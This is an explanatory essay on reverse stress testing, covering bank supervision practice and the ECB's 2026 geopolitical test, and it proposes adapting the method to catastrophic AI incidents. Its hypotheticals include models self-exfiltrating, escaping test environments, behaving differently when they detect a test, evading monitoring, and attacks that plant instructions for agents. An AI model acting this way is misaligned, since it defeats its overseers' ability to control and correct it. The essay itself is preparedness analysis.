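# Backward-working exercises for catastrophic AI incidents

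## What a backward-working exercise is

A backward-working exercise prepares people for a disaster by starting from its outcome. The people who run it first describe an outcome they could not accept, called the failure state. They then work out which events could produce it, which responses would have stopped it, and how early each response had to start. The method comes from the older fields of banking and safety engineering. Banks call it reverse stress testing, and their supervisors have required it for years. Safety engineers use similar methods to find out how an aircraft or a chemical plant could fail. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI), and the governments that oversee them, also rehearse for serious accidents and attacks, but they mostly work forwards, with players responding to a scenario that somebody has written.

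### Incidents, agents and loss of control

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm, or nearly does, because it malfunctions or because of how someone uses it. Most are small. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), a paper that discusses Chinese emergency planning, classes an incident as catastrophic if it is likely to kill at least dozens of people or cause billions of dollars of damage. This threshold matches the top tier of China's plan for natural disasters, though planners could choose a different one. Incident response is everything people do between the first sign of trouble and recovery: noticing the problem, judging how serious it is, containing it, telling those affected and restoring service.

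A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Much of the current worry is about what these companies' models do as AI agents. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, by two Federal Reserve researchers (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), describes an agent as a model that runs in a loop with tools, observing, planning and acting over many steps, while people review its work late or only in part. Its actions can include moving money, sending messages, editing records or running code. A loan officer has time to question an older kind of model's estimate of, say, how likely a borrower is to default, but an agent may already have made a mistaken payment by the time anyone reviews its work.

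Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, limit or stop an AI system. Published definitions differ on whether harm has to follow. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research institute RAND, includes harm in its definition: human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, and unintended, possibly catastrophic consequences result. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* (2026) defines it as an operator becoming unable to prevent, constrain or reverse unwanted outcomes. Under that definition, control can be lost before anyone is harmed, which would leave other people some time to act.

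### Two questions about the same journey

People usually practise incident response with a tabletop exercise, in which those who would handle an incident talk through their decisions as a scenario unfolds. In *How to get your tabletop exercise started*, an article for the trade publication IT Brew, Hurley describes a facilitator presenting a scenario, such as a ransomware attack, and each team explaining what it would do. As the exercise proceeds, the facilitator adds injects, which are new information the players must deal with. A consultant who runs exercises for energy companies gave Hurley the example of a chief information officer stuck in an elevator.

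A backward-working exercise is a tabletop exercise in which the organisers ask, "What would have to happen for us to fail?" Normally, the organisers of a tabletop exercise pick an event and ask what happens if it occurs.

A family of four with a two o'clock flight might ask what happens if the train to the airport is cancelled. They would call a taxi, pay more and arrive with half an hour to spare, so they feel prepared. They could instead ask what would have to happen for them to miss the flight. The answers include a cancelled train, but also an expired passport, a suitcase that reaches the desk after bag drop has closed, and two parents who each believe the other packed the documents. The expired passport is the worst of these, because if a replacement takes three weeks, nothing the family does on the day will help. They would need to check the expiry dates a month earlier, and planning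 for a cancelled train would not have led them to do that.

### How forward exercises miss dangerous cases

The taxi plan is fine, but the family's way of choosing its scenario was flawed, and organisations choose theirs in much the same way. Organisers tend to pick events they can manage because an exercise takes up senior people's time, a scenario that ends in helplessness can look like a waste of that time, and the facilitator needs some idea of what a good answer would be.

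Some of the risk trade's own working rules point in the same direction as this argument from incentives. According to a practitioner's account published by GARP, the Global Association of Risk Professionals, stress scenarios had to be extreme enough to capture effects that ordinary days do not show, but plausible enough for planners to guess what choices they would have. To find the right level, planners often started at three to ten times "value at risk", a measure of the loss that a portfolio should exceed only on rare days, and looked back to the crashes of 1929, 1987 and 2008. These rules are sensible for stock markets, but they exclude any scenario in which nobody can guess the available choices, and planners cannot use past events to set the level for a hazard that has no history.

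Commercial tabletop exercises have a similar bias. Howard Foard, who directs exercises at the consultancy Booz Allen, told Hurley that he likes clients to arrive with a clear challenge to test, such as a weak plan for crisis communications. This keeps the exercise focused, but it also means it starts from a weakness the client already knows about.

Careful work on AI follows the same order. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) examined how the US government would cope with three threats: an AI system that escapes human control, the theft of a powerful model, and users who bypass a model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. For each threat, they wrote a plausible scenario, listed ways to detect it and respond, and then looked for gaps. They warn that the scenarios do not cover every form a threat could take. But this procedure only finds gaps in the handling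 of the chosen scenarios, so the results do not show whether a scenario is missing.

Nagaraj and Lee phrase the two questions as "how bad is scenario X" and "what scenario breaks us". They think working backwards matters most when analysts cannot list the dangerous scenarios in advance, which they argue is usually the case with AI agents. Their main reason is that attackers adapt. Someone who hides instructions in a document for an agent to read will change tactics when the defences improve, whereas a recession does not adapt to a bank's defences. Future attacks could therefore be worse than any past attack. Testing is also less informative, because a model that detects a test may behave differently in it.

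A single attack can also make harmful actions more likely, suppress the records that would reveal them and open more systems to the agent, all at once. In a simulation by Nagaraj and Lee, attacks triggered 3% of all sessions but 98% of the worst 1%. Nagaraj and Lee chose the inputs for illustration and calibrated none of them to a real deployment, so the percentages are not forecasts. Still, the pattern suggests that people who design exercises by changing one factor at a time, or by picking from typical days, will rarely find the combination of factors that causes the damage.

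Working backwards gives the family a way to search for problems. To board, they need valid documents, bags on the belt, enough time and a flight that is actually leaving, and they can ask how each of these conditions could fail. This still takes imagination, and the result is only as good as the list of conditions. A family that leaves documents off the list may never think of passports. But the list is usually much shorter than one of everything that might go wrong on a journey.

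### The five steps

1. Fix the failure state. The organisers describe the outcome closely enough that two people would agree on whether it had happened. "A bad start to the holiday" will not do; "not on board when the doors close" will.

2. Trace its causes. Starting from the failure state, the organisers ask what must have been true just before it, and what must have been true before that. A common tool is the fault tree, a diagram that breaks a failure down into the combinations of events that would cause it.

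3. Set trigger thresholds. A trigger threshold is an observable condition that obliges someone, as soon as it occurs, to start a stated response. The family might decide that a passport with less than six months left means an application for a new one the same day.

4. Order the response. A response sequence lists the actions in order, with who takes each and how long it takes. By adding up the times and counting back from the failure state, the planners find the latest moment at which the response could begin and still work.

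5. Rehearse it. The players now go through the sequence as the causes unfold, usually in a tabletop exercise, and find out whether the decisions and the timings hold up. If they do not, the planners return to the thresholds or the sequence and change them.

Unlike other exercises, a backward-working exercise uses a scenario that the organisers derive from the failure. Participants still rehearse it in chronological order.

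This procedure draws on both bank supervision and safety engineering. *Reverse Stress Testing Geopolitical Risk in Corporate Credit Portfolios* (2026) defines the banking task as looking for combinations of risk drivers that could plausibly produce an adverse outcome fixed in advance. Some analysts use expert judgement to write the scenario as a story, while others search for it with a mathematical model. Safety engineers contributed the fault tree and later methods for tracing causes through the whole arrangement of people, rules and machines meant to keep a system under control.

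### Prevention has had most of the attention

Two of the five steps, the trigger thresholds and the response sequence, concern what people do once something has started to go wrong. AI planning for this is thin. Frontier developers publish safety policies that set out what they will do as their models become more capable. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, finds that these policies contain much the same commitments, which are mainly ways to prevent harm. Developers commit to testing models for dangerous capabilities, protecting the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, limiting misuse, and halting development or deployment if the safeguards fall short.

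Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that the policies neglect what happens when prevention fails. He credits the companies with setting clear internal triggers for stricter safeguards, but finds that the policies lack triggers and response plans for events that cut across companies and sectors. In one of his examples, a model copies itself out of its developer's systems but then fails to improve itself, so nobody can say how dangerous the situation is. Developers, cloud providers and government agencies would have some of the most important conversations for the first time in the middle of the crisis. Somani and colleagues had already reported in 2025 that no clear thresholds existed for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response.

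Mengesha attributes the neglect to incentives. A company that slows a launch or pays for standby capacity bears the full cost, but everyone benefits, including its competitors. He proposes a public registry where developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and agencies would file "if-then" plans for a shared library of scenarios. The registry would reveal conflicts and gaps in the plans. This is also a forward method, because an expert panel would choose the scenarios first.

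A serious argument for emphasising prevention is that no response can undo some harms, such as the theft of data. Nagaraj and Lee prove a version of this in their model. If an action is irreversible and human review cannot intercept it, no budget for detection or repair brings the risk within the set limit, so the action must be made impossible. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, draws a related distinction between cases in which regaining control would be extremely costly and cases in which it would be impossible. Containment applies to the costly cases. For the impossible ones, he recommends spending now on restricting what an AI system could attack.

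These arguments limit the case for response planning but don't defeat it. Mengesha accepts that prevention matters most for the very worst risks. His claim is about where additional effort helps most, given that even prevention that is about 99% reliable lets some failures through. The proof by Nagaraj and Lee covers only irreversible harm that nobody could have intercepted. In many large incidents, only part of the harm would be of this kind. In a data theft, for example, responders can't undo the loss of the first records but may still be able to protect others. Working backwards from a particular failure is one way to find out how much of the harm responders could still have limited, and until when.

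Rehearsals are becoming more common. OpenAI runs preparedness exercises, according to NDTV's *AI Companies Prepare For Public Backlash After Potential Catastrophic Incident* (October 2026). Finance leaders of the G7 group of large economies have agreed to hold tabletop exercises on AI cyberattacks, according to The Indian Express' *G7 to launch exercises to guard against AI cyber attacks* (October 2026).

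### No complete published example for AI

As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published an AI exercise that works backward from a fixed failure state and ends with a rehearsed response. In The Business Standard's *How a professional risk manager views threats posed by AI*, the columnist had hoped that 2024 would bring "serious reverse stress tests for AI".

Existing work provides only parts of a backward-working exercise. Nagaraj and Lee come closest, since they state the backward question and build it into a mathematical account of AI agents, but no one has run their theory as an exercise. To trace causes, *STAMP/STPA informed characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies an established hazard analysis from safety-critical industries to AI. The Institute for Security and Technology proposes warning indicators like those intelligence agencies use, and these could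 help set trigger thresholds. Gruetzemacher matches classes of incident to responses, with automatic circuit-breakers for accidents and step-by-step escalation for an AI system that works against its operators.

A closely related method has produced results, though only from a study of documents. *Stress-testing university AI governance* (2026) tested the written AI policies of universities in Western Australia against an imagined AI system whose capability rose in stages, to find where the policies stopped providing a governed way to respond. The policies often provided one while the AI assisted people, seldom once people delegated work to it, and never where it replaced them and acted on its own. The most common weakness was that a policy named a role but gave its holder no criteria or procedure for acting. Like a reverse stress test, the study looked for a breaking point, but it started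 from rising capability instead of a fixed failure, and no officials had to make decisions under time pressure.

A possible counterexample is *Country-Wide Reverse Stress Test*, an online article that describes a country failing because of rapid progress in AI and suggests remedies. It is presented as a thought analysis, so it is an essay that works backward, not an exercise with players. The AI exercises that people have played and written up, such as the RAND series in which participants act as senior US national security officials, give the players a scenario at the start.

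Unpublished examples may well exist. A finished backward-working exercise lists ways to bring down the organisation that ran it, so a developer or a ministry would have good reason to keep that list private.

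## How banks test themselves to failure

A bank in the United Kingdom must draw up a list of ways it could fail. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, treats this as ordinary business planning. The 2018 wording of *Reverse Stress Testing*, a chapter of the PRA's rulebook, requires a firm to run stress tests and scenarios that "test its business plan to failure".

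Most bank stress tests run forwards. A supervisor specifies a scenario, such as a deep recession with high unemployment and falling asset prices, and works out how much each bank would lose. In 2009 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, advised banks to run reverse stress tests as well. These start with a bad outcome and look for events that could cause it. According to *Reverse Stress Testing Geopolitical Risk in Corporate Credit Portfolios*, the Committee suggested starting from outcomes such as insolvency or a breach of the capital rules. It hoped this would help banks find hidden risks, including risks that become dangerous only in combination.

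### What counts as failure

A firm can fail while it still has plenty of money. *Reverse stress testing*, the PRA's guidance accompanying the rule, defines failure as the point at which a firm can no longer carry on its business because the market has lost confidence in it. This could happen when most of its trading partners refuse to deal with it, or when its shareholders will not put in new capital. For example, a bank that borrows overnight from other banks could meet every capital requirement on Monday and be unable to open on Wednesday because the other banks have heard a rumour and stopped lending.

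The PRA may also ask a firm to state the level of financial resources at which it would fail. Because that failure consists of how other people behave, the firm has to estimate the level at which they would start behaving that way.

Under the rule, the firm must identify a range of circumstances that would make its business plan unviable and assess how likely they are. If the risk of failure is higher than the firm will accept, it must act to prevent or reduce that risk. According to the guidance, the measures must be realistic given the time available to react, and the firm should consider changing its business plan. A firm that belongs to a banking group must usually run the test twice, once for itself and once for the group. The firm's senior managers or board must review and approve the test at least once a year, and the firm must update it sooner if markets change substantially.

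The PRA suggests some places to start, such as the collapse of a major trading partner. It also lets firms use the results as a starting point for their recovery plans, which set out how a bank would restore its finances in a crisis.

The weakness in these duties is that each firm decides how much risk it will accept. A board willing to take large risks can review the same list of disasters as a cautious one and conclude that it has nothing to fix.

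### The most plausible way to fail

A bank could fail in many ways, most of them implausible. Nearly every bank would fail if unemployment reached 60%, for example, but a board would learn little from that scenario. A useful reverse stress test therefore needs a way to rank the scenarios that end in failure. The usual mathematical approach, which Glasserman and colleagues helped establish in 2015, is to look for the most plausible one.

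Let x be a list of shocks, with one number for each risk factor and zero meaning no change from today. Suppose the bank's loss is the weighted sum aᵀx, where each entry in a is the loss caused by one unit of the corresponding shock. Let ℓ be the loss that counts as failure. Suppose also that the shocks follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, centred on zero. Its covariance matrix Σ gives how much each factor varies and how strongly the factors move together.

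Under this distribution, the probability density of a scenario is proportional to exp(−½xᵀΣ⁻¹x), so the most plausible scenario is the one with the smallest xᵀΣ⁻¹x. This quantity, called the squared Mahalanobis distance, measures how far a scenario lies from today's conditions, adjusted for how much each factor varies and which factors tend to move together.

A scenario that overshoots ℓ cannot be the answer, because slightly smaller shocks would be more plausible and would still cause the failure. So the problem is to

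minimise ½xᵀΣ⁻¹x, subject to aᵀx = ℓ.

To solve it, attach a multiplier λ to the constraint and set the derivative with respect to x to zero. This gives Σ⁻¹x − λa = 0, and so x = λΣa. Putting that into the constraint gives λaᵀΣa = ℓ, and so λ = ℓ/(aᵀΣa). The most plausible scenario is therefore

x* = ℓΣa / (aᵀΣa).

Each entry of Σa is the covariance between one factor and the loss. A factor can therefore have a large shock in the answer either because it causes large losses itself or because it tends to move with other factors that do.

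For example, a bank might have two risk factors, a rise in unemployment and a fall in property prices. Each is measured in standard deviations, so both variances are 1, and their correlation is 0.5. Each unit of the unemployment shock costs the bank €200 million and each unit of the property shock costs €100 million, so a = (2, 1) in hundreds of millions of euros. The bank fails if it loses €600 million, so ℓ = 6.

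Then Σa = (2 + 0.5, 1 + 1) = (2.5, 2), and aᵀΣa = 2 × 2.5 + 1 × 2 = 7. The answer is x* = 6 × (2.5, 2)/7, or about (2.14, 1.71). The loss is 2 × 2.14 + 1.71, which equals the required 6 apart from rounding. Property prices do half as much damage as unemployment per unit of shock, but their shock is 80% as large as the unemployment shock because the two usually worsen together. If they were unrelated, the answer would be (2.4, 1.2).

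Other scenarios cause exactly the same loss, and the formula provides a way to compare them.

| Unemployment shock | Property shock | Squared distance | Plausibility relative to the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.14 | 1.71 | 5.14 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 5.33 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 0 | 12 | about 1 in 31 |
| 0 | 6 | 48 | about 1 in 2 billion |

A board that prepared only for a property crash would be preparing for the scenario in the last row. The scenario in the second row is nearly as plausible as x*, which is a reason not to treat x* as the only answer. *Reverse Stress Testing Geopolitical Risk in Corporate Credit Portfolios* recommends collecting every failing scenario whose squared distance is within a chosen margin of the minimum. When the loss function is complicated, these near-best scenarios can describe quite different events.

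The paper also suggests measuring how extreme the chosen scenario is by the probability of any joint shock at least as far from today's conditions. In the two-factor example, this score is about 7.6%, while the probability that the bank loses €600 million or more is about 1.2%. The score is higher because it counts extreme moves in every direction, including booms in which the bank makes money.

Losses on real loan books are not linear, so the paper replaces aᵀx with a chain of calculations. Worsening economic and geopolitical conditions raise each borrower's probability of default, by an amount that depends on the borrower's industry, and reduce what the bank recovers after a default. A shared factor makes borrowers likely to default together. The bank subtracts the resulting losses from its capital and compares what is left with its assets, which have also become riskier. The simple formula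 no longer applies, but the problem is still to find the likeliest combination of conditions that would make the bank fail. Structural engineers look for the likeliest combination of loads and weaknesses that would make a structure fail, and the paper uses their term for it, the design point.

### Three percentage points of capital

The largest recent use of the method comes from the European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the biggest banks in the euro area. On 12 December 2025 it announced a reverse stress test of 110 banks, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ECB to conduct reverse geopolitical risk stress test* (2025). The test concerned geopolitical risks such as wars, sanctions and trade disputes. RTÉ reported that the ECB chose to work backwards because these risks are so unpredictable.

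In the ECB's *Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks* (2026), the failure state was a loss of capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors or other lenders lose anything. Supervisors track the best-quality capital, called Common Equity Tier 1 (CET1), as a percentage of the bank's risk-weighted assets. Each bank had to find a scenario that would cut this ratio by at least three percentage points. A bank that started at 15% would end at 12% or lower, weakened but probably still in business, so the ECB's failure state was milder than the PRA's.

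The ECB based the 300-basis-point target on losses over the last 15 to 20 years, a period that includes the global financial crisis and the euro area debt crisis. Among national banking sectors in the EU that lost capital in a given year, the median loss was around 225 to 250 basis points. The ECB considered 300 conservative but not excessively severe. About a fifth of the banks chose a higher target.

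Even a failure state expressed as a single number can be misstated. *Reverse Stress Testing Geopolitical Risk in Corporate Credit Portfolios*, which appeared while the exercise was under way, offers a formula meant to match the ECB's target, but sets the threshold at 97% of the starting ratio. For the bank that starts at 15%, this means a fall of 45 basis points, to 14.55%, instead of 300. A bank that used the formula as written would look for much milder scenarios than the ECB intended.

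Banks could count on support that governments had already approved but not on any new help, such as a rescue package, because the ECB thought it imprudent to plan on extraordinary support. They could still assume that central banks would change interest rates.

### What the banks came up with

The banks wrote a wide range of scenarios, each with up to five triggering events. Common triggers included military conflict, broken supply chains, sanctions, political instability and cyberattacks. Most banks expected their losses to come through the ordinary economy, as customers lost business and failed to repay loans. Others would have lost more from falling interest rates, and banks with large trading operations would have lost more from lower fees and trading income. A supervisor who wrote one recession scenario for 110 banks would miss this variety and learn only how they would cope with that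 recession.

The banks also reported operational problems that their scenarios could cause, though these did not count towards the capital target. Cyberattacks were on 86 banks' lists, and 57 of those banks put them first. Failures at outside suppliers came next, with 44.

The shocks needed to reach the target varied greatly in size. A bank that needs an implausibly severe recession to lose three percentage points of capital may be safe, or, as the ECB pointed out, its models may respond too weakly to shocks. In the two-factor example, if the bank's model put both losses at half their true size, the most plausible failure would appear to require shocks of 4.29 and 3.43 standard deviations, and the board would be falsely reassured.

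Other faults were easier to spot. In some submissions the story did not match the numbers, and a few banks projected lower losses on loans as conditions worsened. Some scenarios had little connection to the parts of the bank's business most exposed to geopolitical trouble. Some banks expected to keep growing through the crisis.

The ECB also doubted the figures for liquidity, which is a bank's ability to pay what it owes when it is due. Supervisors measure it as the ratio of easily sold assets to the cash a bank could lose in a month of heavy withdrawals, and the minimum is 100%. The median bank's ratio fell from 186% to 163% over the scenario's year. Several banks projected hardly any strain, although in past crises banks that lost a lot of capital tended to have trouble borrowing as well. This is a serious omission if failure means a loss of confidence, because the people who lose confidence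 in a bank are often those who supply its cash.

### Plans that work for one bank at a time

The most useful finding came when the ECB asked each bank what it would do if its scenario came true. Most of the answers looked reasonable when considered one bank at a time.

| Planned action | Share of banks | Depends on outside conditions? |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthen IT and recover from cyberattacks | 74% | Largely independent |
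| Step up monitoring and early warning | 60% | Largely independent |
| Suspend or cut dividends | 59% | Partly |
| Reduce or stop new business | 50% | Partly |
| Tighten lending criteria | 47% | Partly |
| Sell loan portfolios or other assets | 40% | Yes |
| Reprice deposits and loans | 39% | Yes |
| Raise new capital | 22% | Yes |

But a geopolitical crisis would probably hit many banks in the same week. If four banks in ten try to sell loans at once, some of the natural buyers will be selling too, and the price will fall. Raising capital will also be harder if several other banks are approaching the same investors that day. The ECB warned that such actions may become less effective when many banks take them together. If half the banks stopped taking on new business, companies would also find it harder to borrow and the recession would deepen, a risk the ECB did not spell out.

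In its announcement of the results on 31 July, the ECB (2026) gave examples of over-optimism, such as planning to sell loans or raise capital at ambitious prices while markets were falling. It also found plans outside a bank's own approved procedures, so perhaps nobody had properly checked whether they would work.

A bank could not easily have found this problem alone. Its plan to sell loans might be sound given everything it knew, and the flaw appears only when someone compares the banks' plans. This is a good reason for one body to collect the results of backward-working exercises, even if each organisation runs its own.

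The consequences for the banks are mild. Supervisors will raise the weaknesses with each bank, and poor risk management could still affect a bank's capital requirements, but the test will not change the ECB's separate guidance on how much extra capital to hold. The ECB also let banks submit the simulation in place of another one due that year, which kept the cost down.

### The strait that some banks missed

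The Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's seaborne oil leaves the Persian Gulf, closed in late February 2026, less than three months after the ECB set the task. *Crisis?* (Pielichata, 2026), an article in the trade publication Risk.net, reported that some banks had focused mainly on tariffs, and its headline criticised the stress test for overlooking the strait.

About a quarter of the banks named a conflict in the Middle East, including the closure of the strait, as a trigger. The conflicts banks mentioned most also included escalation of the war in Ukraine, disruption to trade between China and the United States, and tension over Taiwan. The ECB has not said how many of the banks that named the Middle East wrote their scenarios before the strait closed. Any bank that added the closure in March was describing an event that had already happened.

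The ECB's results do not mention the criticism, but they describe an instruction that answers it. Each bank had to design the plausible scenario most relevant and material to its own business, even if others were more likely. Because a reverse stress test is not a forecast, a bank that lends mostly to local home buyers might have had good reason to write about something else. The instruction also departs from the formula, which selects the most plausible of the failing scenarios.

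This reply is fair, but it does not fully answer the criticism. A bank can only know which scenario matters most to it after considering many, and a bank with large loans to energy-hungry manufacturers that wrote mainly about tariffs probably did not consider enough. The abrupt American tariff announcement of April 2025 had shaken markets, and people who work backwards from a failure can still think first of causes they have just read about. The method made banks find a scenario bad enough to hurt them without making them search widely for it.

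A bank that wrote about tariffs might still have been partly ready for an oil shortage. A bank needs to understand how its losses would build up, and both events can stop a factory from repaying its loan. But they would not hurt all the same borrowers. In the banks' scenarios, energy shortages appeared to damage a wide range of industries.

### What would carry over to AI

The Systemic Risk Centre (2026) published advice that reverse stress tests are an excellent tool and that bank supervisors should use them more. Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, told a parliamentary inquiry that AI-specific stress tests could be "extremely valuable", according to QA Financial's *Standard Chartered legal head flags urgent push for AI stress testing*. He was talking about AI in financial markets, where many firms might rely on similar models that all sell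 at once. This is a narrower worry than a catastrophic incident at a frontier developer, and neither endorsement is evidence that the method would work there.

AI developers could adopt some of these banking practices with little change. A frontier developer's board could approve a list of failures every year, as a British bank's board does. The organisers could forbid players to assume that a government agency will use powers or staff it does not yet have. If several developers ran exercises, somebody could compare their response plans to see whether they conflict. Developers that found the same flaw in their agents at the same time might all call the same few security firms, or all tell customers to switch to a competitor's model.

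In *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, Judge makes an argument against copying banks, based on the first American stress tests, which regulators ran in early 2009 during the financial crisis. They were forward tests, but her point applies to backward tests too. Regulators dared to be rigorous because Congress had already provided $700 billion, which the Treasury could use to rescue any bank that was short of capital and could not raise it elsewhere. Without some way to contain the fallout, regulators hesitate to run a public exercise that might reveal bad news. Nobody has set aside an equivalent for AI. If an exercise showed that one developer's systems could bring down a hospital network, publishing the result might help attackers well before anyone had fixed the problem.

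The ECB partly avoided this problem by publishing combined results and anonymous charts, and keeping its criticism of individual banks for private meetings. An AI regulator could do the same without a rescue fund. However, outsiders would not be able to tell which organisations did badly, so those organisations would face less pressure to improve.

A harder obstacle is that the mathematical version of the method needs two things that AI does not have.

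Banks have an agreed loss function, a rule for turning any scenario into an amount of harm. They and their supervisors had to build it. For the 2009 tests, regulators worked together on models that translated a scenario into loss rates for different types of loan, and repeatedly discussed with the banks what each bank held (Federal Reserve, 2025). The results were in money, so losses on mortgages and company loans could be added together. An AI incident might include deaths, a stolen model, a day without payments and a week in which nobody could switch off an agent, and there is no accepted way to add these up.

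The answer depends heavily on the weights. In the two-factor example, changing them from (2, 1) to (1, 2) changes the answer from (2.14, 1.71) to (1.71, 2.14), so two people who disagreed about which harm was worse would prepare for different disasters. Operators of essential services sometimes avoid the problem by setting an impact tolerance, a limit on how long a service may be down, but a limit on one service does not produce a total either.

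The other missing input is a distribution over scenarios, which gives the probability of each combination of events. Banks have long records of unemployment, inflation and property prices, and the ECB used such records to judge how severe each bank's shocks were. They have much less data on geopolitical events. Grünbichler (2026), in *The ECB's geopolitical stress test needs a price*, argues that only a market could establish what insurance against these losses should cost, and no such market exists. Researchers have at least built indices of geopolitical risk, some from text. Catastrophic AI incidents have no comparable record, and attackers change their methods in response to defences, as Nagaraj and Lee stress.

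Suppose the two factors in the example were how often AI agents attempt harmful actions and how often monitoring misses them. A developer might not know whether these rise together. They would if one attack both misdirected the agents and hid the evidence, but they might move in opposite directions if a burst of attempts put the monitoring staff on alert. Changing the correlation from 0.5 to −0.5 moves the most plausible failure from (2.14, 1.71) to (3, 0) and cuts the chance of a loss of 6 or more from about 1.2% to 0.03%. A developer that assumed the second correlation without any measurements to support it would stop worrying about its monitoring and think itself more than 40 times safer.

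An AI developer could still skip the mathematics, as some banks do, and write its scenarios as stories, perhaps with the help of a fault tree. But it would then have to decide by argument which scenarios to prepare for first, and the argument would be easier to settle if everyone agreed beforehand on what counts as the failure.

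## Setting the failure state

"An AI cyberattack cripples the banking system" would make a poor failure state. Players could argue about whether a bank is crippled if its app is frozen but its cash machines work, which banks count, and how long the trouble has to last. The wording also names an attack as the cause, which players should work out during the exercise.

A failure state must be observable, preferably by people outside the organisation that runs the exercise. Any shopkeeper can check whether card payments have stopped, but finding out whether a developer has "lost control of its model" depends on what its own engineers can see and are willing to admit.

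A failure state also needs a boundary, such as a named service, place or group of people. Without one, players can shrink the problem until their plan fits it. For example, if the failure state is just "hospitals fail", a team that knows how to restore one hospital's records might claim to have dealt with it.

The failure state needs a time because the harm depends partly on how long the failure lasts. A payment system that stops for ten minutes is a nuisance, but one that stops for a day can leave people unable to buy food. Planners also need a fixed moment to count back from when they work out how early each response had to begin.

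The organisers should leave the cause open. If they write that hackers hijacked the agents, the players will study hackers and probably won't consider a faulty update from the developer, or an employee who gave an agent access to a system it did not need. The ECB's test of euro area banks limited the cause in part, because each bank could lose its capital by any route as long as the trouble began with geopolitics. An AI exercise also needs some limit. If the failure state does not mention AI, the players may trace it back to a flooded data centre, which is worth preparing for but is not the purpose of the exercise. A reasonable compromise is to describe what the AI systems are doing at the moment of failure and leave open how that came about.

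### The company or the public

A British bank works back from its own failure, the point at which the market has lost confidence in it. A frontier developer could likewise start from the point at which it no longer has the customers, funding or permission to continue. Or it could start from harm to the public, such as deaths or the loss of an essential service. The choice matters because either outcome can happen without the other.

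Suppose a developer's model gives a small group the expert help it needs to release a nerve agent, and 60 people die. Fines under the New York State Legislature's new law on frontier models, the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, would barely affect the company's finances. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a large developer for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. These penalties apply to failing to publish or report what the act requires, making false statements, or ignoring the company's own safety framework. A developer counts as large only if its yearly revenue exceeds $500 million, so a first penalty would cost it less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. The act gives victims no new right to sue, though it doesn't change their rights under other laws, and the developer can still argue that somebody else was responsible. Lawsuits might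 still ruin the company, or its customers might leave. But if the group also had textbooks and a trained chemist, the company could keep growing through years of litigation.

Suppose an agent escapes a test environment and engineers stop it within the hour, before it reaches anyone else's computers. The company reports this honestly. Two of its largest customers cancel, and the investors about to fund its next data centre withdraw. If the company spends faster than it earns, it could be insolvent by the end of the year, even though the incident hurt nobody. It could even lose its permission to operate in New York over paperwork, because the RAISE Act bars large developers from running a frontier model there without a current disclosure statement.

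Under the act, a fall in the value of a company's shares also does not count as damage to property, so a panic that wiped out $100 billion of shareholders' wealth and did nothing else would not be a catastrophe.

Working back from the company's failure can also make the wrong responses look successful. If the failure is losing customers, then keeping the incident quiet or writing a good apology would count as a response that works, even though neither helps a family that cannot pay for its shopping.

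There are still decent reasons to choose the company's failure as the failure state. A board understands insolvency, can see it coming in the accounts and has an obvious motive to prevent it. Players who think only about the public may also assume that the developer will be there to help. But a developer that collapses during an incident could lose the only engineers who understand its agents. An exercise about public harm can also overlook delayed harm. If thieves copy a model's weights tonight and use them in two years, the public is unharmed this week, but the developer may already have missed its best chance to act.

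For a catastrophic incident, harm to the public is still the better starting point, because everyone outside the company needs the exercise to prevent it. The company's collapse then becomes a possible cause. For example, if the developer runs out of money on the third day, that may be why nobody switches the agents off.

### What the law counts as a catastrophe

Organisers can use a legal threshold for catastrophic harm instead of inventing their own. SB 53, a Californian law on frontier models, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to destroying or damaging property worth more than $1 billion, in a single incident (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in AGORA, an archive of AI legislation).

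For an incident to meet the definition, the model must also do one or more of the following: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evade the control of its developer or user; or act without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

New York now uses the same definition almost word for word. The governor signed the amendments to the RAISE Act in March 2026, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Although both states use 50, it is not a natural threshold. An earlier version of the Californian bill set the number at more than 100, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

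Organisers would have to change this definition to use it as a failure state. It describes a risk, so they would need to restate it as an outcome, such as "51 people are dead or seriously injured". They would also need to add a time limit, because without one, a single long incident that seriously injured one person a month would qualify after four years and three months. The definition also specifies the cause through a list of behaviours. A law that regulates developers needs this list to specify which harms concern them, but an exercise does not have to assign responsibility, so its organisers can drop the list and keep the number.

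Both states set a lower bar for the critical safety incidents that developers must report. Loss of control of a frontier model or theft of its weights counts if it causes one death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts even if no one is hurt, provided it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased.

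The EU's AI Act has a category called a serious incident, which the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) explains. An incident or malfunction is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a "serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure"
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
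- serious harm to property or the environment.

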